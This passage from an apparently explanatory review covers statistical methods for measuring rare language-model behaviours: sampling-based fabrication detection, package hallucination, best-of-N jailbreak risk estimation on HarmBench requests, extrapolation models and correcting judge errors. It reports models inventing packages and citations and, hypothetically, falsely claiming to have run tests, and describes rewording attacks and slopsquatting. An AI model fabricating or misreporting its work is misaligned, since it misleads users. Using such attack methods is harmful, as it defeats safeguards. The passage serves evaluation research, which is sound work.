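With two draws, the simple count can take only two values, since the draws either match or don't. The Bayesian estimate also uses the probability the model gave each text, which sets a minimum for the share of that text's group. With this estimate, an evaluator can stop drawing early on prompts where the entropy is already clear, and Ciosek and colleagues report that it matches the earlier method's detection quality with 59% of the draws. An evaluator can't use the full method without token probabilities, which many commercial providers withhold.

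So five draws seem enough to flag prompts worth checking. An evaluator needs far more than ten draws to measure how varied the fabricated answers to one prompt are, unless nearly all the draws fall into one or two groups.

### Invented packages that come back

Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made software, from public registries where anyone can publish. If a model keeps recommending a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and publish malicious code under it. The attack works best when the model invents the same name repeatedly, so *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often invented names recur.

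Researchers used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Some prompts came from programmers' questions on Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the others from package descriptions. The researchers checked each recommended package name against the package registries' January 2024 lists. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% named a package that didn't exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

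For the recurrence test, they randomly picked 500 prompts that had already produced an invented package, ran each one ten more times, and counted how often the original name came back.

| Times the original name came back in 10 repeats | Share of names |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Once | about 3% |
| Two to nine | about 15% |
| All ten | 43% |

A single probability for all names can't produce this pattern. If every name had a 50% chance of returning, only about one in a thousand would return all ten times. Most of the names seem to have either a very high or a very low chance of returning. But ten repeats don't separate these groups sharply, since a name that never returned could still have a probability of up to 26%, and one that always returned could have a probability as low as 74%.

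The 43% applies to the invented names that users receive, not to all the names a model can invent. A name had to appear once to enter the test, so names that the model gives often were more likely to be included. Suppose a model has 100 invented names that it gives every time their prompts are run, and 1,000 that it gives one time in ten. A single draw on each prompt would produce about 100 names of each kind, so the names it always gives would make up about half of the test but only 9% of all the names it can invent.

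The test also doesn't show how consistently the model invents packages. Spracklen and colleagues counted only repeats of the original name, so the 39% may include both prompts on which the model invented a different package every time and prompts on which it never invented one again. They could have measured this from the same draws by recording whether each repeat contained any invented package.

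A model can repeatedly invent a name that other models don't produce. In the same study, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one model. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) sent the same prompts to five newer models and found 104 names that all five invented. Churilov took one draw per prompt, so these results don't measure how often a model would repeat a name.

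### Reasoning models that repeat their errors

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both use agreement across draws as a sign that the model knows the answer, so an invented package that appears in every draw would pass such a check.

Agreement between repeated draws is often a sign that a reference is real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten commercial models for scholarly references and ran each prompt three times. Of the references that appeared in at least two of the three replies, 88.9% were real. The other one in nine or so had no match in three databases. A few of these probably exist, since a web search found 8 of 75 references that the database check had classed as invented.

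How much agreement proves depends on how widely the wrong answers scatter. Suppose a model always answers 80% of prompts correctly and always gets the other 20% wrong, and let C be the chance that two wrong answers to the same prompt coincide. Two draws then agree on all of the 80% and on a share C of the 20%, so the share of agreements that are wrong is

0.2C / (0.8 + 0.2C).

The error rate among answers that agree is 2.4% at C = 0.1, 13% at C = 0.6 and 20% at C = 1. Because 20% is also the error rate without any check, agreement carries no information at C = 1.

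*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, September 2026) measured C in models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. To separate the effect of reasoning from differences in size and training, the study used two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can run with reasoning switched on or off. Althoubi drew eight answers per problem from each model, at a temperature of 0.6, on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice problems.

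If n of the draws on a problem are wrong and nₐ of these give the wrong answer a, the estimate of C for that problem is

Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Althoubi calls this the collision index. If five of six wrong draws share one answer, the index is 20/30, or 0.67. If the six are split across four answers as 2, 2, 1 and 1, it is 4/30, or 0.13.

| Problem set | Model size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
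|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (open answers) | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| MATH-500 (open answers) | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (open answers) | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 |

The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. Reasoning also makes the models more accurate, so the problems they still get wrong might be the ones with a tempting wrong answer. To check this, Althoubi kept only the problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems left, by a median of 0.124. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, because individual comparisons have large uncertainty and cover only two models.

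Althoubi also summarises a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues of how well detectors catch repeated errors. They took fifteen draws per question and separated errors that all fifteen draws repeated from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the errors that varied and 0.46 on the repeated ones, slightly worse than guessing. This is close to what we would expect, because an answer that every draw repeats has an entropy of about zero. Correct answers usually vary at least a little on some questions, so the detector ranks the repeated errors as more trustworthy than the average correct answer.

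More draws don't show whether an answer is true. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, a hundred independent draws will only make it more certain that this is its usual answer. The evaluator has to check the answer against an outside source, or use questions like Naboulsi's, where any answer is known to be invented.

Agreement between draws still helps somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones for reasoning models. Across Althoubi's eight models, the entropy of the eight answers separated right from wrong with an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the draws were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, so there were fewer errors to miss. Whether reasoning also makes models repeat one invented author or package across draws is an open question, because all of these problems had a correct answer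 that the model could have worked out.

### Abstentions in the denominator

A model that declines to answer, or replies that it doesn't know, can't fabricate in that draw. How an evaluator counts these abstentions can reverse a comparison. Suppose two models each answer 100 prompts once:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 10 | 60 |
| Answers with a fabrication | 27 | 20 |
| Answers without one | 63 | 20 |
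| Fabrications per draw | 27% | 20% |
| Fabrications per answer | 30% | 50% |

Model B appears to fabricate less if the evaluator divides by all draws, but half of the answers it gives contain an invention.

In Churilov's results, for example, GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of the prompts, far more than the other four models. The denominator in the fourth column below is the number of generations that were not refusals.

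| Model | Refusals | Invented package, share of all generations | Share of generations without refusals | Invented share of package mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 2.15% | 3.14% | 5.02% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 2.34% | 2.37% | 3.63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 2.66% | 2.71% | 4.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 2.75% | 3.39% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 3.39% | 3.69% | 4.77% |

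Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest fabrication rate per generation, the third lowest when refusals are excluded, and the highest per package mentioned. Excluding refusals doesn't make the comparison entirely fair, because a model may refuse the prompts on which it would have fabricated most. Churilov also counts empty replies as refusals and ran this model at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, so the 31.5% may not reflect how it behaves in ordinary use.

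Whether to divide the number of fabrications by draws or by answers depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The rate per draw is the chance that someone who sends a prompt receives a fabrication, and the rate per answer is the chance of a fabrication once the model has answered. On a question about a non-existent paper, abstaining is correct, so it should count in the model's favor, as it does in the rate per draw. On a question about a real paper, a model could reach a rate per draw of zero by never answering, so the evaluator should report the abstention rate too.

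Responses that list several items raise a similar problem. If one response names a single real package and another names nine packages, six of them invented, the pooled fabrication rate is 60%, but the average of the two responses' rates is 33%. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports both figures for eight models. The pooled rate was higher in most configurations because prompts that produced long lists also produced more invented packages.

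A response can also lack citations because the prompt didn't ask for any. Naser found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't request them. Naboulsi compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. The effect of asking for citations on the fabrication rate was 47.8 points higher for the trained versions than for the base models. Two tests with different wording can therefore give very different rates for the same model. A token cap can have a similar effect, as a later section explains.

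Abstentions also affect the measured stability of the fabricated content. If a model fabricates in all ten draws and names ten different authors, the entropy of the names is 2.30. If it abstains seven times and names three different authors in the other three draws, the entropy is 1.10, although the names are no more consistent. The collision index is zero in both cases, so it is the better measure for comparing models that abstain at different rates.

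## Estimating behaviours too rare to appear in the sample

A hundred draws without a fabrication are still consistent with a fabrication rate of up to 3%. A much rarer behaviour will usually be missing from the sample, but it can still matter, because a popular model answers far more requests than an evaluator can send. Evaluators therefore extrapolate, either to more draws on the same prompts or to more prompts. Both depend on an assumption about probabilities too small to measure directly.

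### What the behaviour rate leaves out

Two models can have the same overall fabrication rate of 1% but differ in how many prompts ever produce a fabrication. If a model has a 1% chance of fabricating on every prompt in a test, about 63% of the prompts will produce at least one fabrication within 100 draws. If a model always fabricates on 1% of the prompts and never on the rest, only that 1% will ever produce one, however many draws the evaluator takes.

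| How the per-prompt probabilities are spread | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every prompt | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 | 1% | 7.0% | 21.7% | 37.3% |
| 10% on a tenth of the prompts, 0% on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 100% on a hundredth of the prompts, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

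The first and last rows are the highest and lowest any-of-k rates that a 1% behaviour rate allows. A prompt's chance of showing the behaviour within k draws rises steeply at first as its per-draw probability p increases, then levels off. If two prompts each have a p of 1%, each has a 63.4% chance of showing the behaviour within 100 draws. If one is at 2% and the other at zero, the average chance is 43.4%, because doubling the first prompt's p raises its chance by less than the second prompt's chance falls.

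Changing the number of attempts can reverse a comparison. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested GPT-4.1-mini on harmful requests reworded in different ways. One kind of rewording produced fewer harmful answers than another on a single attempt, but after 15 attempts it had produced a harmful answer to more of the requests.

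The spread matters only when someone repeats a prompt. If 100 people each send a different prompt, picked at random from a large population, each response has a 1% chance of containing a fabrication. The chance that at least one of the 100 responses contains a fabrication is 63%, whichever row of the table describes the model.

An evaluator who has at least k draws on each prompt can estimate the any-of-k rate without any assumption about the spread. If x of b draws show the behaviour, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes at least one occurrence is

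1 − C(b − x, k) / C(b, k).

If a behaviour occurs twice in 100 draws, the estimated chance of seeing it at least once in 10 draws is 19.1%. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the formula is undefined when k (the number of draws being predicted) is larger than b (the number taken), so it can't estimate the chance for 1,000 draws from a sample of 100.

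Treating x/b as the true probability p in 1 − (1 − p)^k tends to predict too low a rate, because a prompt with no occurrences in the sample gets a predicted chance of zero however large k is. A prompt with a true probability of 0.3% has a 74% chance of showing nothing in 100 draws, but a 95% chance of showing the behaviour at least once in 1,000.

### The beta-binomial model

A better approach is to estimate how the probabilities are spread over all the prompts, including those with no occurrences so far. The usual choice is a beta distribution, in which the density at probability p is proportional to

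p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1).

The average probability is α / (α + β). When α is below 1, the density rises steeply as p approaches 0, so many prompts have very small probabilities.

Averaging the binomial formula over the beta distribution gives the chance of x occurrences in k draws on a randomly chosen prompt:

C(k, x) × B(x + α, k − x + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Software then finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The formula allows for the uncertainty in each count, including counts of zero.

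With α and β fixed, the share of prompts that have not shown the behaviour after k draws is the average of (1 − p)^k over the distribution. Feng and colleagues derive the exact value, B(α, β + k) / B(α, β), and an approximation for large k:

share not yet showing the behaviour ≈ c × k^(−α),

where c depends on α and β but not on k. The reason for the power of k is that, after k draws, most of the prompts still without an occurrence have probabilities below roughly 1/k. Near zero, the share of a beta distribution that lies below 1/k is proportional to (1/k)^α.

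For example, if α = 0.4 and β = 4, about 26% of prompts have not shown the behaviour after 100 draws. Ten times as many draws multiply that share by 10^(−0.4), or 0.40, which leaves about 11% after 1,000. If α were 0.1, ten times as many draws would reduce the share by only about a fifth. The share of prompts that have shown the behaviour therefore grows more slowly towards 100% when α is smaller. Feng and colleagues reverse this relationship in one sentence of their paper, but their formulas are correct.

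### Prompts with no occurrences

At large k, the prediction depends almost entirely on the prompts with the lowest probabilities, which are the ones that the sample describes worst.

Suppose the behaviour never appears in 100 draws on each of 50 prompts, but appears often on another 50. If the model can never show the behaviour on the first 50, the share of all 100 prompts expected to show it at least once in 10,000 draws is 50%. If the probability on each of those 50 is 1 in 10,000 per draw, the share is about 82%. In that second case, there is still a 61% chance that the behaviour appears in none of the 5,000 draws on those prompts, so the evaluator could easily see the same data in both cases. The assumed distribution of probabilities across prompts therefore determines which estimate the fit gives.

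A beta distribution can't include prompts with a probability of exactly zero, so it always predicts that the any-of-k rate will eventually reach 100%, even if some prompts never produce the behaviour. Kazdan and colleagues simulated 100 problems, half with a success probability of 0.3 and half with zero, so the true rate levels off at 50%. When they divided the draws evenly across the problems, the fitted model predicted too high a rate for 1,000 draws, and the error shrank slowly as they added draws.

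Feng and colleagues describe an extension that assigns a share π of prompts a probability of exactly zero, so that the predicted rate levels off at 1 − π. This removes the unwarranted assumption that the rate must reach 100%, but the evaluator must also estimate π. A larger π with a larger α can fit the same counts about as well as a smaller π with a smaller α, and the two fits diverge only beyond the range of the data.

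Kazdan and colleagues instead change where the draws go. Their procedure gives each new draw to the prompt with the fewest occurrences so far, and breaks ties in favor of the prompt with the fewest draws. In their analysis of a simpler estimator, the ideal number of draws on a prompt is proportional to

√(p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1)).

This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so for a prediction about 1,000 draws, prompts with a probability near 1 in 2,000 need the most attention. Prompts on which the behaviour has already appeared several times need little further attention.

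Choosing draws in response to earlier results does not distort this fit, although it can bias a simple average, as in the earlier example of an evaluator who stops at the first refusal. Each choice depends only on results already seen, so it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't contain α or β. The procedure helps most when a test has many easy prompts and a few hard ones. If nearly every prompt has a very low probability, there are few draws to reallocate, and the allocation is almost even.

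### Predicting a thousand draws from a hundred or fewer

Kazdan and colleagues wanted to predict pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They use the same any-of-k rate for harmful answers. They took existing records of 10,000 attempts per prompt on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They fitted a statistical model to a small part of each record, with an average of 1 to 100 attempts per prompt, and compared its predictions for 10 to 1,000 attempts with the full record.

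An older method fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k. Kazdan and colleagues object that the fitted points are not independent, because they come from the same draws, and that a power law may appear only at values of k larger than the sample. In their tests, the line often predicted success rates above 100%. The beta-binomial predictions were the closest to the full record across their models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the older methods.

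They also ran a simulation with 64 problems and 256 draws in total. The typical error at 1,000 draws was about 0.2 percentage points. But they had spread the probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, so the model's central assumption was true by design. On real prompts, fitting the model to even unlimited data would only produce the best-fitting beta distribution, which may give the wrong any-of-k rate.

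Feng and colleagues report more detailed errors on real requests. They made 100 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests and predicted how often 1,000 attempts would produce at least one harmful answer. They did this for all twelve combinations of two models, three ways of rewording the requests and two judges. The wording could change between attempts, so these were not strictly draws on a fixed prompt, but the statistical model requires only that attempts on each request be independent and have a constant chance of success.

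Their preferred estimator uses the fitted α but not β. It multiplies the observed share of requests without a success after n attempts by (n/N)^α to predict the share after N attempts. Its mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut of using x/b. The shortcut did not overestimate the rate in any of the twelve combinations, which is consistent with the earlier argument.

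The accuracy also depends on the number of requests and the number of attempts per request. With 80 requests instead of 159, the mean error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 it rose to 2.9. The error was 2.3 points at 50 attempts per request and 1.3 points at 200.

These results support extrapolating to about ten times the sample size for behaviours that most prompts eventually produce. The true any-of-1,000 rates ranged from 72% to 100%, so the study provides little evidence about a behaviour that appears on one prompt in a thousand. The largest error was 6.05 points, with a predicted rate of 82.5% and a true rate of 88.6%.

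The choice of judge changed the rate being predicted by more than the typical prediction error. For the same model and kind of rewording, the two judges' any-of-1,000 rates differed by 4.1 points on average and by 9.6 points at most. An accurate extrapolation therefore matches the rate a particular judge would produce after 1,000 attempts, including that judge's false positives.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

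A developer may worry more about the millions of different prompts that users send than about one person repeating a prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a behaviour for each prompt in a small set, then use those estimates to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. Most of the authors work at Anthropic.

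The beta-binomial predictions depend on the prompts with the lowest probabilities. This forecast depends on those with the highest, and it uses only the top ten. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, predicts that for many distributions the far end of this plot is close to a straight line. They fit a line through the ten points and extend it. If Q(n) is the probability that one prompt in n exceeds, the line implies that −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n.

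For example, suppose one prompt in 100 produces the behaviour with a probability above Q = 0.01%, and one in 1,000 with a probability above Q = 0.1%. The values of −ln Q are 9.2 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln Q by 0.75. If the ratio stays the same, −ln Q falls to 5.2 for one prompt in 10,000 (Q = 0.56%) and 3.9 for one in 100,000 (Q = 2.1%). On this forecast, a set of 100,000 prompts would be expected to include one on which the model shows the behaviour about one time in fifty.

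In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one specific harmful output from the model's token probabilities instead of taking repeated draws. This takes little compute and works even for outputs too rare to sample, but it leaves out every other wording with the same content. They used the probabilities from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

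The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of more than 3,000. The method therefore usually gives a useful idea of the order of magnitude but sometimes fails badly. It underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

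A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku did use repeated draws, with 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. A prompt that never produced the behaviour had no usable score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Jones and colleagues took 500 draws per prompt when fewer than ten prompts produced it. Their predictions were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten, and they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half 75% of the time. These probabilities were much larger than in the main experiments, and large probabilities leave less room for errors measured in powers of ten.

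| Work | Observed | Predicted | How far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazdan and colleagues | An average of 1 to 100 attempts per prompt | Any-of-k rate | Up to 1,000 attempts | Mean squared error more than 10 times lower than older methods for some models |
| Feng and colleagues | 100 attempts on each of 159 requests | Any-of-1,000 rate | 10 times as many attempts | 1.66 points on average, 6.05 at most |
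| Jones and colleagues | Probabilities on 100 to 1,000 prompts | Highest probability in a larger set | 10 to 900 times as many prompts | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time |

None of these tests reached the scale of a widely used model's deployment. Kazdan and colleagues used records that can't measure probabilities below 1 in 10,000, so they couldn't check the fit below that level. Jones and colleagues argue that their line could extend to billions of prompts, but they tested it over at most about three powers of ten. They also drew both sets of prompts from the same source, so the forecast may no longer apply if users start sending different kinds of prompts after release.

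*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones, which avoids extending a fitted curve. If a tenth of prompts pass a first level of severity, a tenth of those pass a second, and 30% of the prompts that pass the second reach the target, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. At each stage, the procedure generates new prompts that pass the current level, so the events it counts are always common enough to measure. The paper reports estimates from as few as 200 responses.

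The method works only for behaviours that vary by degree. Eshra and colleagues measured response length and the amount of repeated text, but a yes-or-no refusal label has no intermediate levels. Their prompts also come from a mathematical procedure rather than from users. The estimates changed considerably with the details of that procedure, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

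### Starting from a model that shows the behaviour often

Developers often have a version of the model that shows the behaviour more frequently, such as one with less safety training. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses such a version for importance sampling. The evaluator draws responses from the less safe version and weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe version. The sum of the weights, divided by the total number of draws, estimates the original model's rate. If a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 100 under the less safe version and 1 in a million under the original, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence.

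The weights can vary enormously for long responses, because each weight is the product of one ratio per token. If one version makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000. A few responses may then determine the estimate.

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from May 2026, also uses the models in between. "Logit" is another name for a token's score before softmax. At every step, the software mixes the two models' scores:

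λ × original score + (1 − λ) × less safe score.

At λ = 0 the mixture is the less safe model, and at λ = 1 it is the original. The evaluator measures the behaviour at several values of λ where it is still common enough to count. The method's developers found that the logarithm of the rate is roughly linear in λ when the rate is below 50%, so they fit a straight line and extend it to λ = 1. If the rate is 10% at λ = 0.5 and 1% at λ = 0.7, the line predicts about 0.03% for the original model. At that rate, direct sampling would need roughly 9,500 draws for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

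The developers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and on a version of it with the tendency to refuse removed. They used HarmBench requests that the original model had never complied with in 100 draws. Some of these requests got at least one compliant answer in 100,000 draws, and the rest got none. The developers used AUROC to measure how well the predicted rates separated the two groups. Logit Path Extrapolation did as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer draws, and better than importance sampling.

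The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking prompts by risk. A method can rank prompts well even if all its probabilities are ten times too high, so the result doesn't show that an evaluator can measure a rare rate to a given precision with a thirtieth of the draws.

The developers acknowledge that the method requires a second model in which the behaviour is more common, and that the straight-line relationship is an observation that may not hold elsewhere. An outside evaluator of a commercial model usually has neither the second model nor the full token scores.

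The line can also leave out behaviour that the second model doesn't share. Suppose the original model invents a citation once in 100,000 draws and falsely claims to have run a test once in 10,000. If the second model often invents citations but never makes false claims about tests, mixing in more of it makes only invented citations more common. The line would then give an estimated fabrication rate near 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is about 11 in 100,000.

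## How judge errors build up over many draws

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer to a set of prompts, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its harmless responses. The measured behaviour rate is 2%, however many draws the evaluator takes, but the measured any-of-k rate rises with k. The chance that the judge flags none of 100 responses to a prompt is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, so the measured any-of-100 rate is about 87%, although the true rate is zero.

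If the judge flags each harmless response independently with probability f, the any-of-k formula gives the false rate, with f in place of p.

| Harmless responses wrongly flagged | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% | over 99.9% |

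To keep the false any-of-100 rate below 5%, the judge can wrongly flag no more than about one harmless response in 2,000. Confirming this accuracy would take about 5,800 harmless responses with no false flags.

The table assumes that false flags fall on responses at random. If the judge instead flags every response to 2% of the prompts and no responses to the rest, the any-of-100 rate stays at 2%. Real judges probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

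Missed cases matter less as k grows. A judge that misses half of all harmful responses halves the measured behaviour rate. But if a model answers a prompt harmfully 10% of the time, that judge still has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one of 100 responses. The modal response is the least sensitive of the three quantities to judge errors, because occasional false flags change the majority label only when the vote is already close.

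### Correcting a measured rate

An evaluator who knows the judge's TPR (the share of harmful responses it catches) and FPR (the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags) can correct a behaviour rate by solving the earlier equation from Chouldechova and colleagues for the true rate α. With r for the measured rate, collecting the terms in α gives r = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, so

α = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

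Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

For example, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% might flag 5% of 10,000 responses. The corrected rate is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 3.4%. Of the 500 flagged responses, about 307 are harmful and 193 are not. The judge also misses about 34 harmful responses. The raw rate is too high because false flags outnumber misses. With this judge, false flags and misses cancel out at a true rate of 16.7%, and above that the raw rate is too low.

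This formula can't correct an any-of-k rate, because the TPR and FPR describe single responses. One alternative is to count a prompt only if it has more flags than the judge's errors would explain. With an FPR of 2%, the judge will wrongly flag six or more of 100 harmless responses only 1.5% of the time. But this rule would find only about 7% of the prompts on which the model gives a harmful answer once in 100 draws, so it would miss most of the prompts that the extra draws were meant to find.

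### When the correction becomes unstable

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, called Youden's J. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the TPR to exceed the FPR, since otherwise the judge does no better than guessing. With a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, J is 0.1, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

The evaluator also has to estimate the TPR and FPR from responses that people have labeled, which adds uncertainty. If the judge labels n responses, and people have labeled m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless ones to measure the judge's accuracy, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

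[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J².

More draws shrink only the first term. In the example above, with 100 human-labeled responses of each kind, the standard error is 1.7 points if the judge labels 1,000 responses and 1.5 points if it labels an unlimited number. Labeling 1,000 harmless responses by hand instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.9 points without any new draws.

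For rare behaviours, the correction depends mainly on the FPR. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. In a sample of 164 human-labeled pairs, the judge, GPT-5.4, recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The estimated FPR is 3.2%, but its Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 9.0%. If a judge with this record flagged 5% of responses, every flag could be a false positive. The paper carries this uncertainty into its final intervals by resampling the judge's error rates along with the data.

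A judge's error rates on one model's responses may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but raw labels from the judge Mistral Large showed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. J was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model with a confidence interval, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models.

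### A hundred draws on fifty unchanged requests

The any-of-100 rate varied greatly with the judge in the October 2026 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on Llama 2 7B, an older model. They sent the 50 harmful requests as originally worded, at a temperature of 0.8. Besides the three results given earlier, they report a trained classifier's verdict and the single-draw rates.

| Way of judging | Successful requests with one draw | Successful requests with 100 draws |
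|---|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B with written criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | not reported | about 42% |

The 100% in the first row could come from a model that rarely complied. If 5% of responses to every request lacked a listed refusal phrase, one draw on each of the 50 requests would have an 8% chance of finding no such response. With 100 draws on each, the chance of finding at least one for every request would be 74%. The keyword rule checks only for refusal phrases, so it isn't exactly wrong to pass incoherent text. The error arises when someone reads its result as a rate of harmful answers.

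The Qwen3 judge had instructions to treat a response with no relevant content as a refusal, which should exclude most incoherent text, but also to choose the higher score when unsure.

Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the successes that appear with more draws. Safety training may have made harmful answers rare without eliminating them, so repeated sampling produces some. Or more draws may simply produce more incoherent text, some of which the judge counts as a success. They take the 42% and 50% figures as a hint that suppressed behaviour contributes, but they call this a hypothesis.

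The 50% figure alone can't settle the question, because a judge that read every response and wrongly flagged 0.7% of them at random would report 50% even if the model had never given a harmful answer. Nobody measured the judge's error rate in this setting, and it is unclear from the paper whether the judge read all 100 responses or only one selected by another scoring model. The manual review is better evidence, since the reviewer largely agreed with the judge on the requests it had counted as successes, but the reviewer used subjective judgement rather than fixed criteria. Suppression therefore seems the likelier explanation for many of the successes, although the true share could be well below 42%.

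Several checks would help separate the two explanations:

- **Count the flags on each request.** If random false flags at a rate of 0.7% explained everything, about half of the requests would have no flags, a third would have one, and only 3% would have three or more. A request with 20 flags would need another explanation.
- **Repeat the experiment.** Random false flags would move around, so a second set of 100 draws would produce a flag on only about half of the requests flagged the first time. Requests that the model often answers harmfully would nearly all produce one again.
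- **Label responses by hand.** The judge might make the same mistake repeatedly on certain requests, which would survive both of the other checks. People who don't know the judge's labels could read the flagged responses and a random sample of the rest, using written criteria and a separate category for incoherent text.

### Identical responses with different labels

At temperature zero, Larsen's Claude judge sometimes gave different labels to identical responses to the same prompt. Because the responses didn't vary, the differences directly measure random judge error. They occurred on 9 of 154 prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B (5.8%) and 1 of 643 for Llama 3.1 8B (0.2%).

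Qwen's label changed on 81 of the 876 prompts at temperature zero, and at least 9 of these changes came from the judge. The true number is probably higher, because on the 722 prompts where the texts differed, either the model or the judge could have caused a change. If the judge was as inconsistent on those prompts as on the ones with identical texts, it could account for about 50 of the 81 changes. This is a rough guess, because identical responses may be easier or harder to label than varied ones.

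The check also misses consistent mistakes, because a judge that gives the same wrong label to all five copies of a response still passes. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1.0. A lower setting would probably have reduced the variation, but not necessarily the number of wrong labels.

Larsen's comparison of two judges suggests that consistent differences between judges matter more than a judge's inconsistency with itself. Across all temperatures, Claude disagreed with itself on 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen responses. It disagreed with the other judge, Llama 3.1 70B, on 10.9% of the 35,005 responses from these two models. The judges disagreed much more about full compliance, the label that matters most for safety. At least one judge gave that label to 3,453 responses, but both gave it to only 1,417 (41%). The overall agreement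 of 89.1% mostly reflects the large number of obvious refusals.

An evaluator can measure how consistent the judge is by having it label every saved response twice, even if no two responses are identical. If the two labels for one response differ 4% of the time, and the labels for two different draws on the same prompt differ 20% of the time, about a fifth of the variation in labels comes from the judge's inconsistency.

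### Judging responses more than once

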